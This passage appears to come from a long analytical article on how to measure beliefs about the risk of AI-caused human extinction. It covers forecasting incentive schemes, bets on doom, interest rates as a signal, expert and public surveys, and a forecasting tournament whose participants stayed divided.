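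The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors. If a forecaster believes the chance of a disaster is p, and she has a chance s of being around to settle payment after it, her best report is ps / (ps + 1 − p). When p is 10%, her best report is 9.1% if s is 90% and 5.3% if s is 50%.

Prediction markets have the same flaw. People trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2036 can never pay anyone, so the only reason to buy it is to resell it. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every future where its owner is alive, so someone who fears extinction can be as willing to hold it as someone who doesn't. The price of the extinction contract therefore drifts toward zero whatever traders believe.

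The delay in payment distorts the price in the other direction. At 4% interest, $1 in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of survival won't pay more than 68 cents for the survival contract. An observer who subtracted that price from $1 would wrongly conclude that traders saw a 32% chance of extinction.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. If she expects the others to research the question and aim for the truth, her best guess about their median is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday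 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three agree. They could answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and any of these answers wins if all three give it. The paper proposes including at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious, since they can then match her only by doing the work themselves.

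This assumes that careful people will reach the same answer, but they often disagree about AI risk. Carlsmith first put the risk at 5%, and the superforecasters who reviewed his argument put it at 1%.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to predict ten things that anyone could check on June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The Brier group competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier scores, and the reciprocal group competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, regardless of accuracy. The median error was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group, on a scale where lower is better and one unit is the spread of the control group's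 scores. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, and both beat the control group.

So people predicted about as well when their target was a good panel's answer as when it was the true answer. The test is less informative about extinction. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a separate expert panel, whereas the proposed method has two similar groups predict each other. Everyone also knew that the real oil price would be available within weeks, and the superforecasters were competing to predict it accurately. For extinction, nobody can check whether a panel's median is close to the truth.

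In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 COVID-19 policies would affect deaths. The teams' estimates largely converged, but because the method rewards agreement, their convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. Lehmann cites a more relevant experiment on low-probability events, in which Atanasov and colleagues (2025) scored people against a combination of other people's forecasts. Compared with simply asking people for forecasts, this improved accuracy about as much as using the Brier score did.

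The main danger of rewarding forecasters for matching another group's median is that they will report what they expect that group to say instead of what they believe. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% earns most by writing 1%.

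Karger and colleagues reply that a panel with a strong record is unlikely to be biased, and that large teams will usually find any relevant fact. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team helps with missing facts, but most disagreement about AI is over how to interpret facts that both sides know. Someone with an unpopular interpretation still gains by hiding it. The choice of panel matters too, since people predicting what AI safety researchers will say would give much higher numbers than people predicting what superforecasters will say.

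Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for threats to humanity, and the 2022 tournament on such threats used it. They argue that even modestly better forecasts one to five years ahead could save a great many lives in expectation. That is a good reason to try the method, but organizers should also ask forecasters for their own estimates and publish both numbers.

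### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, which can reward people for holding a minority view. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of the score depends on the accuracy of the predictions. The other part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

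Suppose a survey asks researchers whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 is above 5%. Their predictions average 20% for "yes" and about 80% for "no", but 30% of them actually say yes. Each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. (The method uses a geometric average of the predictions.)

Respondents do better by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who considers the risk high expects more colleagues to answer "yes" than one who considers it low does. She therefore expects the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, which makes "yes" the better answer for her.

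The argument assumes that everyone else is honest too, and that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Neither assumption is safe for AI. Carlsmith, for example, knew that his circle was unusually worried about it, so he had little reason to treat his own opinion as typical. The method also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so members of a profession would still be paid if they all sincerely made the same mistake.

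Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But few respondents can work out how their answers determine their pay, and an incentive can't motivate people who don't understand it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check. He found the evidence for them limited and weak, and does not yet recommend them for research, policy or business.

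### A bet that pays the pessimist first

In 2012, the economist Garett Jones suggested a simpler way around the problem. According to *Betting on bad futures*, the person who expects the world to end receives money upfront and repays a larger sum if the world survives.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken over.

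Doubling money in 13 years, after inflation, is a real return of about 5.5% a year. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended.

At a real interest rate of 2%, the $200 due in 2030 was worth 200 / 1.02¹³, or about $155, in 2017. Yudkowsky has to pay only if the world survives, so if p is the chance of doom, the bet costs him (1 − p) × $155 on average. This is less than the $100 he received only if p is above about 35%. Caplan gains if p is below that.

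The 35% figure comes from comparing the bet with making no deal. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2%, he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and the bank couldn't have collected after doom either. The loan would therefore have been better for him however likely doom was. Purely as a way to make money, the bet suits only a pessimist who can't borrow for less than 5.5%.

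Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky, or his heirs if he has died, will pay. If Caplan thinks there is a 20% chance that they won't, he can expect to gain only if the chance of doom is below about 19%.

Yudkowsky took the bet half-jokingly to get Caplan to bet on human survival, not to make money. Caplan had never lost a bet, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. Yudkowsky warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view of the odds, so nobody should infer from it that he thought doom by 2030 was more than 35% likely.

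Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, for $250 now against $500 plus inflation on January 1, 2030. With less than four years to run, the break-even chance of doom is about 46%, and the implied interest rate is around 19% a year or more. Colbourn had accepted similar terms in 2024, when €10,000 went to a group campaigning to pause AI development and he promised to pay €20,000 plus inflation if he was alive at the end of 2027. He put the chance that he would never have to pay at about 50%, which fits the terms. But he said he mainly wanted to show that he was serious, and he also said banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular. The terms a person accepts, even for a large bet, can therefore depend as much on their motives and access to credit as on their beliefs.

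Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, though he thinks they obviously should borrow. That is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom, but a borrower who puts the risk at 10%, as Hubinger does, would still expect a 90% chance of having to repay.

### Interest rates as a measure of fear

Few people will ever bet on extinction, but almost everyone saves or borrows. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that a widespread belief in near-term doom would therefore raise real interest rates. People who expect to be dead in 2040 have less reason to save for it, so borrowers would have to offer more to persuade them to lend. Expecting an economic boom has the same effect, because people who think they will soon be much richer would rather spend now. In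 a simple version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + 2 × expected growth in consumption

The 2 is a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If all investors accepted Hubinger's 10% and spread it evenly over the decade, the second term would add about one percentage point to the rate.

Chow and colleagues found that high long-term real rates have tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found a similar link in survey data from 89 countries. This evidence supports the growth term but has little bearing on extinction. In their original online post in January 2023, they observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong.

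Even if interest rates did rise, nobody could tell whether people feared extinction or expected faster growth. An extra half percentage point of expected growth would raise rates as much as Hubinger's 10%. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a third reason for high rates. If a household's share of the future AI workforce depends on its wealth when AI arrives, households will compete to build up wealth before then. In his model, this competition could push rates to between 10% and 16%.

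Low interest rates are not clear evidence that people are unworried about AI either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth brings. If it brings only more of what people already have, they may not bother to save, but the prospect of a new treatment for aging would give them an excellent reason to. Uncertainty also encourages saving. So does the fear of a disaster that people might survive, such as a war that kills a quarter of humanity, so expecting some kinds of catastrophe would push rates down.

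Markets may also be slow to correct a mistake about extinction. A trader who thinks others underestimate the risk can bet on rising interest rates, but she profits only if they become worried before the catastrophe. A small group of worried investors also has little influence on the price. If investors with 5% of all wealth accepted Hubinger's figure and the rest saw no danger, the wealth-weighted average estimate of yearly risk would be only about 0.05%.

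In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at how interest rates moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

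If the simple theory is right, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to make both extinction and plenty less likely. If the effects of all 30 releases were permanent, they would have lowered that yearly probability by about 3 percentage points in total, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3%.

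Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth to rich people who save more of it, or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, explores the second explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This suggests that investors care about who will profit from AI. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but nobody can extract a probability of extinction from these changes in yields.

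### Forecasts of smaller disasters

Disasters short of extinction leave people alive to check the forecasts and pay for accuracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2026 survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding any catastrophe by 2030 would be only 15%. Reaching 2030 without one would therefore be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. But the risks are probably linked, and the definition also includes harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which people may never agree has happened.

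The forecasting site Manifold has a series of markets on how many people an AI disaster will kill before 2029. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* described them, 28 people had bet on whether the toll would reach 100,000, and fewer than 15 had bet on each of the others. A few confident traders can set the price in markets that small.

The AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, according to Harford. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

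These estimates are broadly similar to those of human experts. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe of this kind a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. The agreement may be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because AI forecasters can draw on published human estimates.

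An AI forecaster collects no prize, so it has no incentive to report zero. But its developers can train and test it only on questions whose answers people survived to learn, and the answer to "Will humanity die out this year?" has always been no. A system trained only on extinction questions would score best by giving extinction a probability of zero. Its record on smaller disasters is more useful because those sometimes happen, and a system that gives them too low a probability scores worse.

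## What researchers, forecasters and the public say

Many of the best-known estimates of the danger from AI come from people who are not paid for accuracy. AI Impacts, for example, pays researchers about $50 for completing its survey, whatever they answer. The table below lists the main group estimates with the outcome and deadline for each. "Middle half" means the range left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. A dash means the published summary does not give the figure.

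| Who answered | How many | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,321 | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Middle half spans 19 points; mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 1,489 | December 2024 | The same, combining three versions of the question | None or 100 years, depending on the version | 10% | Middle half 1% to 25%; mean 18.2% |
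| AI safety leaders at a summit | 59 | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Middle half 14% to 50%; mean 34% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | – | May–June 2026 | An AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | – | May–June 2026 | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% | – |
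| Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament | – | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | About 3% | – |
| Metaculus users | – | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 2100 | 5% (a mean), about 3 points of it from AI | – |
| AI forecasters of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | – | 2026 | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | 2030, 2050 | Below 0.5%, below 5% | – |

### Researchers who publish on AI

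AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It published the results 21 months later, in September 2026.

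The median probability researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean on the most general version of the question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers' preference for round numbers probably exaggerates the change in the median, as with the differences between question versions in 2023. Across all three versions, the share giving at least 10% rose from between 44% and 48% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

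A quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower, and a quarter were 25% or higher. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes from these quartiles that the field can't agree on anything, so non-experts have no consensus to trust. The estimates do vary widely, but researchers agreed more about what to do, with 72% wanting more research on AI safety. Researchers split evenly on whether faster or slower progress would make them more hopeful.

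In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

The main dispute about these surveys is over who replies. Critics suspect that researchers who see no danger ignore the invitation. AI Impacts thinks this has little effect, and points to several checks it made in 2023. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few left when they reached the questions about extinction. Only 10% reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could be AI safety specialists. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave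 the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

These checks cover people who took part, so they are much weaker evidence about those who never opened the email. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which leaves more room for bias. Judging roughly from the quartiles, for the median of all invited researchers to be as low as 1%, those with estimates above 1% would have had to reply up to three times as often as the rest. That seems unlikely for an invitation that doesn't mention risk. By comparison, the largest gap in response rates that AI Impacts describes is for women, who replied at about two thirds of the overall rate. A smaller bias is easier to imagine and would still matter. If researchers who put the danger at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply, they would make up 34% of all those invited, rather than the 51% found among respondents.

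Some of the bias may go the other way. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a higher median answer than others but were less likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks the 2024 sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, where many of the people working on the newest systems are employed, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample is drawn from.

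### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine let the organizers publish their answers. Their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or more. Three quarters gave at least 14%, above the AI researchers' median of 10%.

The question behind the 25% median covered extinction and permanent disempowerment from any cause, so the median is not an estimate of death from AI. One respondent expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not be bad. A third would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if people as they exist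 today were gone. Someone asking about their own survival would want to count that future.

One critic complained that most of the people invited came from a single school of thought, so the survey amplified views already common among them. The organizer agreed that the group leaned that way, but thought its members still held a wide range of views.

Selection can raise estimates even among people with no special knowledge. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a mean estimate of 50.5%, well above the summit's 34%.

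### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

The institute describes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Under rapid progress, half of the century's 10% risk comes before the end of 2050. Someone who held all the median beliefs would expect the yearly risk after 2050 to be about half of what it was before.

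Panelists with high and low estimates agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before one that large occurred.

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public's estimate was 35%.

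Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ widely because studies define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe even if nobody died, while the LEAP definition requires more than 800 million deaths. An expert could therefore give more than 10% in the first study and 0.08% in the second without contradiction.

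The panel also estimated the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median estimate for this century was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

### Which estimates can be compared

Estimates are easiest to compare when the same people answer about two scenarios, as the LEAP experts did, or when an organization repeats a question with a similar sample, as AI Impacts does. The summit's 25% and the researchers' 10% are harder to compare. The outcomes are similar, but the summit's question included causes other than AI and stopped at 2100. The deadline probably explains little of the gap, since it hardly affected the researchers' answers in 2023. The wider range of causes would raise the summit's figure, and so would the choice of participants.

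The AI Impacts and LEAP figures describe events that only partly overlap. A permanent AI takeover that left everyone alive would count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP. An AI-designed virus that killed 15% of humanity would count for LEAP, but it would count for AI Impacts only if the survivors also permanently lost control of their future. Suppose a researcher gives an 8% chance to a permanent takeover that kills no one and a 2% chance to AI killing everyone within a few months. She would answer 10% to AI Impacts and 2% to LEAP. The gap between the two groups may therefore come partly from differences in the questions.

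Extinction is easier to compare with the LEAP outcome. LEAP counts extinction as a catastrophe unless it takes many years, so a person's probability of extinction should not exceed their probability of the LEAP outcome by the same date. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the 2022 tournament's estimate of extinction from AI at about 3% this century. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives almost the same figure for AI's contribution to the Metaculus forecast. Both are between the LEAP medians for 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. These figures are consistent if the forecasters expect progress between the two scenarios, or if the LEAP experts think that most catastrophes would leave survivors.

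Most of these estimates also include the respondents' guesses about what governments will do. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists must be counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. Citing their low estimates as a reason not to regulate would be circular.

### What the public thinks

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO between September 13 and 15, 2026, less than a week after Coxon's resignation. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% a moderate risk. The Blaze reported that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that about two thirds warned of "moderate risk".

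The three groups add up to 63%, but only the 17% chose an answer that clearly means destruction is more likely than not. A person who puts the chance at 5% might call it a moderate risk or a significant one, so the poll can't yield an average probability.

YouGov had asked 1,770 American adults a similar question for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to become too advanced for people to control. "Somewhat likely" and "moderate risk" are different answers, and many people who see a moderate risk of something don't think it likely, so the two polls don't show that fear of destruction rose from 53% to 63% in a year.

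The LEAP survey gives another reason to doubt that most people hold such a strong belief. If more than half of the public thought AI would probably destroy humanity by 2050, the public's median probability for an AI event that kills 50 people by then would have to be above 50%, but it was 35%. The samples differ, and some of YouGov's respondents may have had a later date in mind, but many were probably expressing worry more than making a forecast. SmarterArticles also notes that 85% of the chatbot users in the YouGov survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, which is compatible with fearing what later AI systems will do.

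In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% called it highly plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. A major risk could be a small chance of a huge disaster, so a researcher could answer "highly plausible" and still give extinction a low probability.

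None of these polls asked people for their own chance of being killed by AI. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 200 years could answer "very likely" to YouGov and still put their own risk of being killed by AI close to zero.

### What individuals have said

Individual estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the estimate of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, below 0.01%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives figures for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports the estimate of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called it "ridiculously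 high".

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", with no further definition | None | Cited in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity | None | March 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
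| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | None | 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None | 2026 |
| Marcus Williams | 70%, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Extinction | Three years | September 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | "Doom", with no further definition | None | Cited in 2025 |
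| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No percentage, but "everyone dies" | Extinction, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None | 2025 |

Amodei's and Hinton's estimates in this list refer to different risks, though the numbers are similar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's full answer, which combined the risk of a model going wrong with the risk of people, organizations or countries misusing it. Many of those disasters would leave survivors. Hinton was answering a question on the BBC's *Newsnight* about AI killing every human within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

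Published lists often omit such details. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* repeats a Wikipedia list of estimates, which it describes as probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The list gives 50% for Paul Christiano, although in 2023 he put the chance that most people would die at 20%. It also gives 50% for Hinton, which is close to his own estimate before he adjusts for other experts' views. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly treats the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six as a probability of extinction, although it was for existential catastrophe within a century.

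The people on such lists are not a representative sample of any group. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Members of safety teams are overrepresented, and most of those who agreed to take part had something they wanted to say.

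The most alarming entries are also conditional. Yudkowsky's warning applies only if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and Williams's 70% applies only without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted the 70% but thought there was an even chance that governments or companies would act in time would estimate the overall risk at 35%, or more if some risk remained after they acted.

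## Why the estimates differ so much

Many published estimates differ because they cover different outcomes or deadlines. But that doesn't explain the disagreement in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where two groups of well-informed people answered the same questions and argued for months. Their final estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century still differed by a factor of about eight.

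### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could persuade each other. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. From June to October, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute offered money for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts, because it could not reward accurate forecasts of extinction.

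Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. These were the median estimates for extinction caused by AI:

| Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts | AI experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their estimates.

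Part of the gap comes from the 5,000-person threshold. Several teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, because two million people live in the Sahara, some tribes have no contact with the outside world, and an AI would have little reason to hunt these people down. When the question was about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters' median rose to 2.13%, and the experts' median was about four times theirs instead of eight times. The threshold hardly matters for most people's own risk, because a disaster that spared only remote tribes would still kill them.

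Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts was about what AGI would do once it existed, rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold, though the wording of the two questions differed slightly.

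Some participants blamed the format. One said that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% in response to the tournament's results. He said he went no lower mainly because of McCluskey's account of the skeptics' arguments.

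Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may have kept disagreeing because they mainly looked for support for what they already believed. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after four months of sharing evidence. This bias would be stronger on questions so distant that no result is likely to embarrass the forecaster. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

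Extreme long-range forecasts can also have a reasonable explanation. Someone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence, and expects it in the 2040s, would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's views is harder to excuse, and may come from spending time with people who agree. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so their medians come from the persistent minority of an already unusual group.

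### Whose short-range forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. If the better forecasters had also been the more worried ones, or the less worried ones, that would have been a reason to trust one side about extinction. The institute published the comparison that September in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

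Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

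| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

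Faster progress in AI would raise all four outcomes, so they clearly aren't independent. If they were, we could multiply the four ratios, and the experts' forecasts would have fitted the results about 65 times better than the superforecasters' did. Treating the outcomes as a single surprise and comparing the averages gives a ratio of about 2.5.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They seem to have expected faster progress in technology generally, which would explain both their better forecasts on AI and their worse ones on climate.

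Among the tournament's participants, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with long-range estimates of risk for any threat. Among the public, more accurate people tended to give lower estimates, but that may only mean that careless respondents write large numbers. So the record supports the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't show whether they are right about the danger.

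More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. The worried group were experts recommended by the project's funder and by effective altruists, and the skeptical group were nine superforecasters and two experts. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of opinion in general. Rosenberg (2025) later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

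Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years or more. Over the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

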